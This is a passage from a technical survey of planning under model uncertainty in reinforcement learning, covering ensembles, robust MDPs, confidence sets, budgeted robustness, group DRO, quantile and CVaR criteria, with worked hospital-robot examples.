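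### Ensembles in place of a posterior

Calculating the best policy for an epistemic POMDP is rarely practical. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues note that planning over beliefs typically takes more computation than planning over states alone. For tasks with image inputs, even the posterior is hard to represent. Researchers therefore use an ensemble, a small group of separately trained networks, as a rough sample from the posterior.

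Ghosh and colleagues' algorithm, LEEP, trains four policies. Each trains on its own random selection of the training levels, drawn with repeats allowed, and is penalised for differing from the combined policy. The combined policy gives each action the highest probability that any of the four gives it, then rescales these probabilities to add up to 1. It therefore randomises most where the four disagree. For example, if one policy gives a left turn a probability of 0.9 and another gives a right turn 0.9, the combined policy takes each turn half the time, but if all four give the left turn 0.9, so does the combined policy.

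LEEP was tested in 2021 on Procgen, a set of video games that generate new levels automatically. Agents trained on 200 levels and then played the full range of levels. LEEP beat PPO, the standard algorithm it builds on, in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and matched it in BigFish. With only 50 training levels of Maze, PPO did worse on new levels than the random policy it started from, but LEEP did not. An ensemble without the disagreement penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP.

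Earlier work had found a large gap between training and test performance in these four games, and Ghosh and colleagues call their approximation crude. Another limit would remain even with more members, because every selection contains only levels from the training set. If none of those levels has a ramp, no member trains on one. The members might still disagree about ramps, but Young's eight networks show that they might also agree without having learned anything about them.

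Later work also uses ensembles, but with different members. In *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) train new networks to copy a finished policy. They prove a bound, under certain assumptions, on how well the copies generalise. The bound supports using several copies and training them on as much data from the training environments as possible. In their experiments, an ensemble trained on diverse data did significantly better in new environments than the original agent.

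In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) return to the posterior. They work on offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent must learn from a fixed dataset without trying anything out. Their algorithm, NEUBAY, fits 100 models of the environment to the data and uses them to simulate runs, on which it trains an agent with memory. Each simulated run uses one model from start to finish. Many earlier methods switch models at every step, which treats the environment as if it were redrawn each time, although it is unknown but fixed.

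Most offline methods penalise actions that the data don't cover. Ni and colleagues show the drawback with two slot machines that the agent can play 100 times in total. The data cover only the first, which pays out half the time. With a large enough penalty, the agent never tries the second machine, however good it is. An agent trained on the posterior tries it briefly and then settles on the better one. Suppose ten plays are enough to tell which machine is better. The agent then loses about 4 payouts if the second machine pays out 10% of the time, and gains about 40 if it pays out 90% of the time.

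On realistic tasks the results were mixed. NEUBAY had the best average score on 7 of 33 datasets, 3 of them by a statistically significant margin. It was among the best methods on 10 of the 18 datasets with poor behaviour or moderately broad coverage, but on only 3 of the 15 with decent behaviour and narrow coverage. On one narrow dataset, adding a penalty for uncertainty raised its score from 54.2 to 105.8. Ni and colleagues suggest restoring such penalties where safety is critical. They also tuned two settings per dataset using results from the true environment, which is common on these benchmarks but impossible before a real deployment.

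### Three meanings of averaging

Researchers use the word "averaging" for three procedures that can produce different policies.

The simplest method is to choose the fixed policy, one that ignores history, with the highest mean return over the candidates. *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* (2024) takes this approach because such policies are easier to compute, analyse and deploy. A policy with memory could do better in principle, but in the paper's tests, those found by existing algorithms did worse than its fixed policies.

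Others score a policy with memory on the same mean. This is the full Bayesian version, because the policy can adapt as it learns which candidate it is in. The benefit of memory varies by task. When Ni and colleagues removed NEUBAY's memory, its average score fell from 80.1 to 75.8 on one set of simulated walking and running tasks, rose from 64.7 to 66.8 on another, and fell from 43.2 to 1.3 on four mazes.

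In the third procedure, the designers average the candidates' transition probabilities instead of their returns, then find the best policy for the resulting model. *Multi-Objective Approaches to Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Parameters* (2017) notes that this gives a standard Markov decision process with a deterministic optimal policy. The averaged model is much easier to solve, but it may not resemble any of the candidates.

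Suppose a hospital robot can take a short cut over two ramps, one of which is too slippery to cross. The slippery ramp is the first one in world 1 and the second one in world 2, and the two worlds are equally likely. Crossing both ramps gives a reward of 100, a fall gives −20 and ends the run, and a longer route always gives 5.

| Route | Average model | World 1 | World 2 | Mean of the two worlds |
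|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short cut | 10 | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| Longer route | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the average model, each ramp causes a fall half the time, independently of the other. The robot therefore seems to have a one-in-four chance of crossing both, and the short cut scores 0.25 × 100 − 0.75 × 20 = 10. But the robot actually falls every time in both worlds, because exactly one ramp is slippery in each, a fact the average model omits. Averaging the returns preserves this fact and selects the longer route.

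Planning for a single best estimate can fail in a similar way. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from control engineering. Without control, a system's deviation from its target grows by a factor of 1.05 at each step, but the estimated factor is 1.01. The best controller for that estimate subtracts 0.0424 from the factor. This would shrink the deviation if the estimate were right, but the true factor becomes 1.0076, so the deviation doubles about every 92 steps.

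Fujinami and colleagues also compared three ways of designing a controller for a three-dimensional system, over 500 random seeds: domain randomisation, a minimax method that minimises the largest regret over a confidence region, and planning for the single estimate. With data from few experiments, domain randomisation and the minimax method both stabilised the system sooner than planning for the single estimate. With more data, domain randomisation improved faster than the minimax method and eventually improved at the same rate as planning for the single estimate. The researchers had centred the sampling distribution on their estimate and matched its width to their uncertainty, which is much more favourable than guessing at ramps without any data.

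### When averaging is a good rule

Averaging is easiest to justify when the designers have good grounds for the prior, the system will be deployed many times, and mistakes are recoverable.

Having many deployments helps only if they are largely independent. Suppose one company polishes the ramps in all thousand hospitals, and there is a 2% chance that its polish is dangerous. The average return is the same as if each hospital had a separate 2% risk. But robots will slide in either none of the hospitals or all thousand, rather than in about twenty.

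Chen and colleagues make recoverability precise by assuming that an agent can get from any state to any other within D steps on average. With a finite number of candidates, the regret of the best policy with memory then grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so the loss per step shrinks over time. Without that assumption, the regret can grow in proportion to the number of steps. In their example, the agent must choose between several one-way routes, only one of which leads to any reward, and it cannot tell which. No rule can choose well there, but the example shows why a guarantee about long-run averages offers little assurance about irreversible harm.

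Even when mistakes are recoverable, the best policy on average may do poorly in an unusual world. Another of Chen and colleagues' constructions has 405 equally likely worlds and 100 steps. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives less than 0.25 in 404 of the worlds and a reward of 1 in the last. Trying the second action once loses more than 101 in total reward across the 404 worlds, but can gain at most 50 in the last one. The best policy on average therefore never tries it, and in the last world it earns half the reward it could have.

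Even a rare disaster affects an exact average if it is bad enough. Ghosh and colleagues show that a policy can be the best in 99% of candidate environments and still do worse on average than acting at random, because of its losses in the remaining 1%. In Fujinami and colleagues' control problem, an unstable system has infinite cost, so a controller that fails to stabilize any positive share of the distribution has infinite average cost.

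Training, however, uses only a sample of episodes. If a ramp appears in one episode in a million, a run of 100,000 episodes has about a 90% chance of including none, and the size of the penalty for an accident there then has no effect on the policy. Even disasters that are sampled may be left out of an update. Fujinami and colleagues' algorithm cannot use an infinite gradient, so each update omits the sampled systems that the current controller fails to stabilise. Rare environments also do little to steer training away from a proxy goal, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that averaging permits goal misgeneralisation for this reason.

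Engineers can simulate ramps more often than they expect the robot to meet them, so that the sample includes ramps. If they reduce the weight of each ramp episode to compensate, the average they are maximising stays the same, and Fast remains the best of the hospital robot's three policies. If they don't reduce the weights, they have changed the prior, and with enough ramp episodes training will favour Careful.

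## Planning for the worst candidate environment

A ramp that appears in one training episode in a million has almost no effect on an average. Under the worst-case rule, its rarity makes no difference once the designers include it in the candidate set. The designers could apply the rule to three finished policies and three environments by reading a table, but a real robot has a choice of actions in every state. Even 20 states with 4 actions each allow about a trillion deterministic stationary policies, and the candidate set may contain infinitely many environments.

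Iyengar (2005), in *Robust Dynamic Programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, showed how to find the best policy without listing them all. They study robust Markov decision processes, in which the designers know only a set that contains the transition probabilities. The objective is

max over π of min over e of J(π, e)

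Researchers often describe this as a game. The planner picks a policy, then an imaginary opponent called nature picks the candidate environment in which that policy does worst.

### The robust Bellman equation

When engineers know the transition probabilities, they can solve a Markov decision process by dynamic programming, which works backwards from later states to earlier ones. The value V(s) of a state is the best expected return from there onwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

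V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ × sum over s′ of p(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ]

The robust version uses the least favourable probabilities in a set P(s, a), which holds every distribution over next states that the designers consider possible for that state and action:

V(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s, a) of [ r(s, a) + γ × sum over s′ of p(s′) × V(s′) ]

Suppose the hospital robot is at a junction, each step costs 2 points, and γ is 0.9. If it crosses the lobby, it reaches a clear corridor worth 100 with probability p, and otherwise gets stuck in a crowd, which is worth 20. The designers' best estimate of p is 0.8, but they are only confident that it lies between 0.6 and 0.9. The service corridor always leads to a state worth 75. Updating the value of the junction, a step known as a backup, takes three calculations:

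- Lobby, best estimate: −2 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20) = 73.6
- Lobby, worst case: −2 + 0.9 × (0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20) = 59.2
- Service corridor: −2 + 0.9 × 75 = 65.5

An ordinary planner would choose the lobby, but a robust planner chooses the service corridor and gives the junction a value of 65.5. The upper end of the interval makes no difference, and the robust planner would switch to the lobby only if the lower end were above 0.6875.

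The values 100, 20 and 75 come from similar calculations at later states. If the task has a fixed length, the planner works backward from the last step. If it has no fixed end, the planner guesses a value for every state and repeatedly updates them all. Iyengar proves that each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so at γ = 0.9, 44 rounds remove at least 99% of it. With finitely many actions, the resulting policy can be deterministic and stationary.

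Each update also requires finding the worst distribution in P(s, a). For the sets that both papers recommend, this takes little more work than computing an ordinary average. In Iyengar's tests on random problems, however, robust planning by repeated updates was noticeably slower than ordinary planning. With 500 states it took almost twice as long, and with 2,000 nearly five times as long, although he had not optimised the code. Nilim and El Ghaoui's conclusion that robustness comes "at practically no extra computing cost" is therefore too optimistic for those problems.

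### Combinations that no environment contains

The robust equation finds the worst probabilities separately for each state and action. This gives the exact answer if the candidate set is rectangular, meaning that the choice of probabilities for one state and action doesn't restrict the choice for any other. Real candidate environments often aren't rectangular, because one underlying fact affects many states.

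Suppose a hospital has two ramps and the cleaners have polished exactly one of them, but the designers don't know which. A robot earns 15 points for a delivery across both ramps and loses 10 when it slips on the polished one. Taking the lift instead earns 2. Ignoring discounting, the ramps return 5 in both candidate environments, so they are the better route. But a robust planner that assumes the worst case separately at each ramp will treat both as polished. It then values the ramp route at −5 and takes the lift, which is 3 points worse in both candidate environments.

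An example that Iyengar takes from economics shows how far the probabilities in a rectangular set can be from the true ones. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are blue or green in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, announces whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. The chance that it isn't green is between 1/3 and 1, depending on the number of blue balls. If it isn't green, the chance that it is red is also between 1/3 and 1. A rectangular set allows any combination of these two chances, so the overall chance of red can be anywhere from 1/9 to 1, even though it is exactly 1/3 in every possible urn.

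A weaker condition, s-rectangularity, lets nature choose separately in each state but allows the designers to link the effects of different actions within a state. For example, suppose a robot faces two doors and knows that exactly one is locked. If it always picks the same door, nature can lock that one, but if it flips a coin, it has an even chance of getting through. The best policy may therefore need to randomise.

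Without any such structure, planning becomes very hard. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) proved in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that for general sets of candidates, even finding the worst-case return of a single fixed policy is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case efficiently. The best policy may also need both memory and randomness. Steimle, Ahluwalia and colleagues (2021) found in *Decomposition Methods for Solving Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Models* that the exact problem is still NP-hard when the set is a finite list of candidates.

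Researchers have proposed several structures between these extremes, including some in which a few common factors drive the probabilities in many states. *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2025) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a structure to be tractable. Only s-rectangular sets meet it in full generality, though many others are tractable in a weaker sense. Designers who want to link the probabilities in distant parts of a building therefore usually have to accept an approximation or a restricted kind of problem.

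### One fixed environment, or a new one at every step

The rectangular model also allows nature to change the probabilities each time the robot returns to the same state, although the designers usually face an environment that is unknown but fixed. Iyengar suggests considering how quickly conditions change. Delays in a road network may have changed by the time a driver returns to the same junction, but data packets return to the same point in a computer network so quickly that the delays are probably unchanged.

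For a stationary policy and a rectangular set, the two versions give the same guarantee. The policy acts the same way on every visit to a state, so letting the transition probabilities change between visits doesn't make the worst case any worse. Nilim and El Ghaoui show that memory doesn't improve this guarantee in a discounted task with no fixed end. Because the set is rectangular, it contains a fixed environment that combines the worst probabilities for every state and action, and no policy can do better than the robust value there. A policy that learns could still do better in the other environments.

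Memory can improve the guarantee when the candidates link the outcomes of several actions. In the earlier example, the agent doesn't know which of two actions leads to the good state. If the environment is fixed, remembering the result of its first try raises its guaranteed return from about 2.37 to about 4.29. If nature can swap the actions before each choice, memory doesn't help, and the guarantee falls back to about 2.37. If nature can also choose separately for each action, both may lead to the bad state. A robust planner that uses a rectangular set can therefore miss the benefit of learning about the environment.

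Nilim and El Ghaoui deliberately accept this loss. They estimate the set from data as if the environment were fixed, because this makes the statistics much easier. They then plan as if the environment could change at every step, because planning for a fixed one seems hard. The resulting guarantee also holds in the fixed environment, but it may be lower than necessary. In discounted tasks of finite length, this gap shrinks geometrically as the task gets longer.

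*On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) classifies robust problems by the information that the planner and the adversary can use. Each can respond to the whole history, the current state and time, or the current state alone. A "worst-case" policy in one paper may therefore solve a different problem from a "worst-case" policy in another.

### Building the candidate set

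The simplest method is to choose a range for each uncertain quantity, such as a car's mass or a transition probability. Nilim and El Ghaoui warn that separate ranges for the transition probabilities may describe statistical uncertainty poorly and make policies very conservative. The ranges allow every estimate to be wrong in the most harmful direction at once, which data would rarely support.

Both founding papers prefer confidence regions, which statisticians construct to contain the true probabilities in a stated share of repeated samples. Let p̂ be the observed frequencies of the next states after n trials of an action. Iyengar's region contains every distribution p that satisfies

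sum over s′ of p(s′) × ln(p(s′) / p̂(s′)) ≤ c / (2n)

The left-hand side is the relative entropy, a measure of how much p differs from p̂. The constant c comes from a standard statistical table and depends on the confidence level and the number of possible next states. For 95% confidence and two next states, c is 3.84.

Suppose the robot at the junction has crossed the lobby successfully in 20 of 25 attempts. The estimated success probability is 0.8, but the lower end of the region is about 0.63, so the robust planner chooses the service corridor. After 80 successes in 100 attempts, the estimate is unchanged, but the lower end rises to about 0.72 and the planner chooses the lobby.

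A building contains many such choices, and the designers may want 95% confidence in all of them together. The usual correction divides the permitted error by the number of state–action pairs (Lobo, Zick and colleagues, 2023, *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*). With 100 pairs, each region needs 99.95% confidence. The lower end of the region for 80 successes in 100 attempts then drops to about 0.65, and the planner chooses the service corridor again.

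Iyengar measured the effect of the set's size on randomly generated stopping problems, in which the agent decides at each step whether to take a reward or pay to continue. At 95% confidence, the robust policy earned about 15% less than the ordinary policy when the estimated probabilities were correct, and more than two and a half times as much under the worst probabilities in the set. The two policies differed in only a few states. He calls the results preliminary, and the worst-case comparison favours the robust policy because it uses the set that policy was designed for. Xu and Mannor, in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, treat performance under the best estimate and performance in the worst case as competing aims, because a purely worst-case policy may be too conservative.

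With little data, the set can become too large to be useful. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) considers sets that limit the total absolute difference between p and p̂. In all the paper's experiments, the limit required by an earlier theorem was 2, the largest difference two distributions can have. The set therefore excluded nothing, and the robust method's safety test failed every time.

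The same theorem leads to a formula for how much data would be enough. One test environment was a grid of 25 squares with four actions and γ = 0.95. By the formula, about 8 million observations of every action in every square would give the designers 95% confidence that the policy planned from the estimates comes within a tenth of the maximum possible return. The bound is loose, so a planner may need far less data in practice.

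Bayesian designers can instead use a credible region, a set that contains a stated share of the posterior probability. The return it guarantees depends on its shape as well as its size. Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, illustrate this with an action that has three possible outcomes, worth 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The posterior mean probability of the bad outcome is about 0.04. They build two regions of almost equal volume, each containing 80% of the posterior. The standard region guarantees a return of −0.06, while the one they shaped around the rewards guarantees 0.16.

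The difference arises because shifting probability between the two good outcomes doesn't change the return. The shaped region is wide in that direction and narrow in the direction that moves probability to the bad outcome. To find a good shape, the algorithm needs the values of later states. Those values depend on the policy, so the algorithm starts with the values from an ordinary plan.

Both regions are distance balls, which contain every distribution within a chosen distance of a central estimate. Iyengar recommended against some popular distances, such as the largest error in any single probability, because they had no basis in statistical theory and their radius was very hard to choose. Behzadian and colleagues have since derived confidence bounds for weighted versions of that distance, which largely answers his objection. Lobo and colleagues show that even well-shaped credible regions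 can be larger than necessary when the goal is a quantile of the return.

Recent work also uses sets of candidate environments that shrink as data arrive. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) learn such a set from sampled transitions and use it to block unsafe policies. Their method permits every policy that is safe in all environments in the set, whereas an earlier method based on intervals was safe but overly conservative. The agent can therefore choose from more policies as the set shrinks around the true environment. In their experiments, the agents stayed safe and their returns recovered as the number of samples grew.

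### Limiting how much can go wrong at once

Bertsimas and Sim (2004), in *The Price of Robustness*, found a different way to reduce conservatism. They study optimisation problems with linear constraints, such as loading cargo without exceeding a weight limit. Each item's weight may differ from its listed value by up to a known amount. Assuming every item has its maximum weight is safe but wasteful, because the items are unlikely to all be that heavy at once.

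Their method introduces a budget Γ, the number of items that the plan assumes may reach their maximum weight. For a whole-number budget, the constraint becomes

listed weight of the load + the Γ largest possible excesses among the loaded items ≤ limit

The plan is certain to respect the limit if at most Γ items are overweight. It will usually do so even if more are, because other items will be underweight. If n weights vary independently and symmetrically around their listed values, the chance of exceeding the limit is at most

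exp(−Γ² / (2n))

Bertsimas and Sim tested this with 200 items whose weights could vary by 10%. Full protection reduced the value of the best load by 5.5%, while a budget of 36.8 items (the method allows fractions) reduced it by 1.54%. With that budget, the formula above limits the chance of an overload to 3.4%, and a sharper bound in the paper limits it to 0.57%.

Bertsimas, den Hertog and Pauphilet describe a similar effect for sets that limit the overall size of the errors. Suppose each of 100 independent errors is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Their overall size, the square root of the sum of their squares, is then always 10. A plan that allows only for errors of overall size up to 3 never has the true errors in its set. Yet the chance that the constraint fails is at most exp(−3²/2), or about 1.1%. A robust plan can therefore be much more likely to satisfy the constraint than its set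 is to contain the true errors.

These bounds assume independence. If the warehouse scale reads 10% too low, every item is heavier than its label, and the load planned with Γ = 36.8 will exceed the limit if it was nearly full. One cleaning company polishing every ramp in a hospital would cause the same kind of failure.

*Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) introduced budgets to Markov decision processes by limiting the number of states whose parameters can differ from their estimates. With a budget of one polished ramp, the planner in the earlier example would correctly value the ramps at 5 and use them. When only the rewards are uncertain, planners can compute the best randomised policy efficiently, but finding the best deterministic one is NP-hard.

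### Worst-case training for classifiers

The same idea has been used in supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues applied group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) to neural networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). The designers divide the training examples into groups and train the network to minimise the loss, a measure of error, in the group where it is highest. This also protects against any change in the mixture of groups, because the average loss over a mixture can't exceed the loss in its worst group.

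The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step it measures the loss on some examples, multiplies each group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with its loss, and rescales the weights so they add up to 1. It then adjusts the network to reduce the weighted loss, so the groups with the most errors have the most influence.

In one test, networks had to identify whether people in photographs of celebrities had blond hair. Fewer than 1% of the training photographs showed blond men, so a network could do well by associating blond hair with women. With the usual settings, group DRO was no better than ordinary training, and both had only about 41% accuracy in their worst group. The networks were large enough to fit almost every training photograph, so the training loss was close to zero in all groups and group DRO had no high-loss group to improve. With a much stronger penalty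 on large network weights, accuracy in the worst group rose to about 87% with group DRO but was only 38% with ordinary training. Average accuracy was about two points lower with group DRO than with ordinary training.

In *Simple Data Balancing Achieves Competitive Worst-Group-Accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) did nearly as well as group DRO by making the groups equally common in training. Group DRO also offered little help with unfamiliar kinds of data, because good performance in the worst training group didn't guarantee good performance in a group missing from the training data. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) trained classifiers on several kinds of images, such as photographs and paintings, and tested them on another, such as sketches. No method they tried, including group DRO, beat carefully tuned ordinary training by more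 than one percentage point on average.

### Environments outside the set

Robust planning has the same limit. Behzadian and colleagues prove that if the set contains the true environment with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's true return is at least the guaranteed value with at least that probability. Their theorem doesn't bound how low the return can be if the true environment is outside the set. Bertsimas and Sim had to assume that the errors were independent to offer some protection outside the set.

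A statistical formula can exclude a dangerous environment without the designers noticing. Suppose the robot has crossed a ramp 100 times and never slipped, so the observed frequency of slipping is zero. Iyengar's region then excludes every environment in which the robot can slip on that ramp, whatever confidence level the designers choose, because the relative entropy is infinite for any distribution that gives slipping a positive probability. Nilim and El Ghaoui also describe a region based on likelihood, which swaps p and p̂ in the formula. With the same threshold, it allows a slipping probability of up to 1.9%. If a slip loses 200 points, the worst case then includes an expected loss of almost 4 points per crossing.

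If the robot has never tried the ramp, n is zero and the limit c/(2n) is infinite. A set based only on data must then include every possible result of crossing, and the planner has to assume the worst one. The designers can exclude some of these results by assuming that new ramps resemble floors the robot has seen, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption.

Neither more data on the known states nor a different choice of distance or confidence level can add a state that the designers left out of the model, such as one in which the robot hits a person. Iyengar also assumes that the designers know the reward function, as do Nilim and El Ghaoui. Their sets of candidate environments can include one where the floor is more slippery than expected, but not one where the designers rewarded the wrong thing.

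## Chance constraints, quantiles and tail averages

Designers who are willing to assign probabilities to environments have less extreme alternatives to planning for the worst one in a set. They can accept a small, stated chance of a bad environment, or average over the worst few per cent.

### What each rule measures and leaves out

A chance constraint needs a measure of harm and a limit. Let H(π, e) be the expected harm from policy π in environment e, such as the number of collisions per year, and let h be the most that the hospital will accept. The policy must satisfy

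P(H(π, e) ≤ h) ≥ 1 − ε

The probability is over the candidate environments, and ε is the highest allowed probability that the policy breaks the limit. The designers can choose the policy with the best average return among those that meet this constraint. The constraint doesn't distinguish a policy that exceeds the limit by one collision in world C from one that exceeds it by a thousand.

*Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2018) instead puts chance constraints on the total cost of a single run, so the probability is over the randomness within that run.

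The quantile rule makes the limit itself the thing to maximise:

max over π and y of y, subject to P(J(π, e) ≥ y) ≥ 1 − q

At q = 0 this is the worst-case rule, and at q = 0.5 it selects the policy with the best median return. It ignores how far returns fall below y or rise above it.

To calculate CVaR, Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020), in *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, use a formula that avoids sorting the environments:

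CVaR(π, q) = max over b of [ b − (average of max(b − J(π, e), 0)) / q ]

Here b is a benchmark return, and the average is over all environments. For the hospital robot's Careful policy at q = 0.10, a benchmark of 70 gives a shortfall of 90 in world C and none elsewhere. The average shortfall is 0.02 × 90 = 1.8. Dividing by q gives 18, so the score is 70 − 18 = 52, and no other benchmark gives a higher score. CVaR does not depend on returns above the tail, so if Fast earned 1,000 in world A instead of 100, its score at q = 0.10 would still be 8.

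The two rules respond differently as q grows:

| q | CVaR of Fast | CVaR of Careful | Choice by CVaR | Choice by quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −200 | −20 | Idle | Idle |
| 0.02 | −200 | −20 | Idle | Careful |
| 0.05 | −44 | 34 | Careful | Careful |
| 0.10 | 8 | 52 | Careful | Fast |
| 0.32 | 71.25 | 71.25 | Fast or Careful | Fast |
| 0.50 | 81.6 | 74.4 | Fast | Fast |

Idle always scores 0. Careful loses 20 points in world C, which has probability 0.02 and so contributes a weighted loss of 0.4 to its tail. Further probability comes from world B and adds 70 per unit, so Careful overtakes Idle when 70 × (q − 0.02) = 0.4, at a q of about 0.026. Over the worst tenth of probability, Careful's weighted total is 5.2 and Fast's is 0.8. Beyond that, the tail includes world A, where Fast scores 20 more than Careful. Fast therefore catches up after another 4.4 / 20 = 0.22 of probability,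 at q = 0.32.

If an accident in world C cost Fast 600 points instead of 200, it would not catch up until q = 0.72.

### Why quantiles are hard to optimise

The quantile rule is the worst-case rule, except that for each policy the planner can first discard environments with a total probability of up to q. The policy's score is then its worst result among the remaining environments. With 100 equally likely candidates and q = 0.05, there are about 75 million ways to discard five of them, and the best choice depends on the policy.

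Mixing policies can also lower the score. Suppose worlds D and E each have a probability of 0.04. One policy returns −100 in D and 100 everywhere else, and another returns −100 in E and 100 everywhere else. At q = 0.05, both score 100. A robot that flips a coin at the start to choose between them has an expected return of 0 in D and in E. Those worlds have a combined probability of 0.08, more than the 0.05 that can be discarded, so the mixture scores 0. An algorithm that improves a policy by small steps may therefore have to pass through worse policies to reach a better one. CVaR doesn't have this problem. Under it, each of the two policies scores −60 and the coin flip scores 0.

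In *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, Delage and Mannor (2010) studied the quantile rule under several forms of uncertainty about rewards and transitions. They found that the problem can be solved efficiently under some forms but is "highly intractable" under others, and the general problem is NP-hard.

One tractable form has known transition probabilities and rewards that follow a joint normal distribution. A policy's return is then a sum over states and actions, in which each reward counts in proportion to how often the policy collects it. That sum is also normally distributed. If m is its mean and s its standard deviation, the quantile score is

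m − z × s

where z is 1.645 for q = 0.05. Standard solvers can maximise this for any q up to one half. The best policy may divide its time between actions. Suppose a robot makes many trips and can take either of two routes, each with a mean reward of 10 and an independent standard deviation of 4. Using one route scores 10 − 1.645 × 4 = 3.4. Splitting the trips evenly cuts the standard deviation to 2.8 and raises the score to 5.3.

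Uncertain transitions are harder to handle because their probabilities multiply across steps, so the return is no longer a simple sum. Behzadian and colleagues did not compare against Delage and Mannor's gradient-based methods because those methods do not work with general posteriors.

If the candidate set is finite, planners can write the problem as a mixed-integer program, which combines numerical variables with yes-or-no decisions, including which action to take in each state and which environments to discard. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz (2019) took this approach in *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* and applied it to disaster relief. Steimle and colleagues noted in 2021 that exact methods of this general kind had handled only small problems.

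### Robust planning as an approximation

Most researchers use robust planning instead. They build a set that contains the true environment with probability at least 1 − q, then find the policy with the best worst case in that set. They therefore fix which environments to discard before choosing the policy, so the guaranteed return cannot be higher than the best quantile score and can be much lower.

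Behzadian and colleagues measured how far the 95% guarantee fell below the best return attainable in the average model. With standard sets, the shortfall was 60% in a river-swimming task and 77% in a task of balancing a pole on a cart. Shaping the sets around the values of later states reduced these shortfalls to 25% and 12%, but reduced the shortfall in an inventory task only from 97% to 90%. Some of the shortfall may be unavoidable, because even the best quantile score can be below the return in the average model.

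Lobo and colleagues explain why credible regions can be needlessly large. A region must contain the probabilities of all the next states jointly, and its guarantee must hold for every policy, whereas a quantile only has to bound one policy's return. For example, the earlier action with outcomes worth 0.25, 0.25 and −1 has an expected return of 0.25 − 1.25p, where p is the probability of the bad outcome. The posterior gives an 80% chance that p is below about 0.077, so the quantile is about 0.15 (Lobo and colleagues put it at 0.17). A standard 80% region, built from 100 posterior samples, extends to p = 0.18 and guarantees only 0.025.

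They also prove that the excess grows with the number of possible next states. With plenty of data and 95% confidence, a credible region is at least 1.5 times as wide as necessary in some direction for three next states, and almost five times as wide for 50.

Their alternative replaces the worst case in the robust Bellman equation with a quantile:

V(s) = max over a of Q_α [ sum over s′ of p(s′ | s, a) × (r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)) ]

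The planner samples many models from the posterior, calculates the action's value under each, and takes the α-quantile of the results. For 95% confidence in the whole policy, the proof requires α to be 0.05 divided by the number of states. With 50 states, each update uses the 0.1% quantile, so this method can still be conservative. Like a rectangular set, it ignores links between errors in different states and actions.

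Lobo and colleagues compared the methods on models they had not used for planning. The table shows the 5th percentile of returns, so higher numbers are better. The two pest-control tasks differ in the number of posterior samples.

| Method | River swimming | Inventory | Pest control (small) | Pest control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile updates | 68.5 | 458.0 | −3,102 | −4,577 |
| Standard credible region | 67.3 | 369.7 | −5,615 | −6,013 |
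| Shaped credible region | 67.9 | 454.1 | −5,290 | −5,408 |

The differences in river swimming are within the margin of error. In inventory, shaping the region recovers almost all of the loss, but in pest control the quantile updates still perform clearly better.

### Combining the average with the tail

A quantile policy may sacrifice a good deal of average performance and still leave a disaster in the part of the distribution it discards. Soft-robust methods instead maximise

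(1 − λ) × average return + λ × CVaR

where λ sets the weight on the tail. For the hospital robot at q = 0.10, Fast has an average of 90.8 and a CVaR of 8, and Careful has 77.2 and 52. Careful is the better policy once λ exceeds about 0.24.

This score is also an average under a less favourable prior. With λ = 1, it uses the worst prior that gives no environment more than 1/q times its original probability. At q = 0.10, that prior raises world C from 0.02 to 0.20 and world B from 0.08 to 0.80, which leaves nothing for world A. Fast then averages 0.80 × 60 − 0.20 × 200 = 8, the same as its CVaR. Using CVaR at q = 0.10 therefore protects a designer whose original prior understates world C by a factor of up to ten. With λ = 0.5, the largest factor is 5.5, and every world keeps at least half its original probability.

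Finding the best soft-robust policy is NP-hard too, and the best policy without memory may need to randomise. A planner who picks the policy with the highest estimated return tends to pick one whose estimate is too high. Lobo and colleagues (2020) prove that scoring each policy by its average return over the posterior removes this bias. If the score also puts weight on CVaR, the chosen policy's return is on average at least as high as its score. The proof assumes that the true environment is drawn from the planner's prior.

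They tested the approach on a pest-control problem with 51 population levels and five treatments. They fitted a posterior to 300 observations and drew 100 models from it. The policy for the average model had the highest mean return but a significant probability of losing more than $5,000. A policy based on a credible region was safer, but it had a lower mean return and still had a heavy tail of losses. The soft-robust policies offered better combinations of mean and tail returns.

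The 2023 comparison had more mixed results. A soft-robust method had the best 5th percentile in the inventory task, at 460.6, but scored −6,933 in the larger pest-control task, worse than the credible-region methods in the table. At the 30th percentile, it beat the quantile updates in river swimming and the larger pest-control task.

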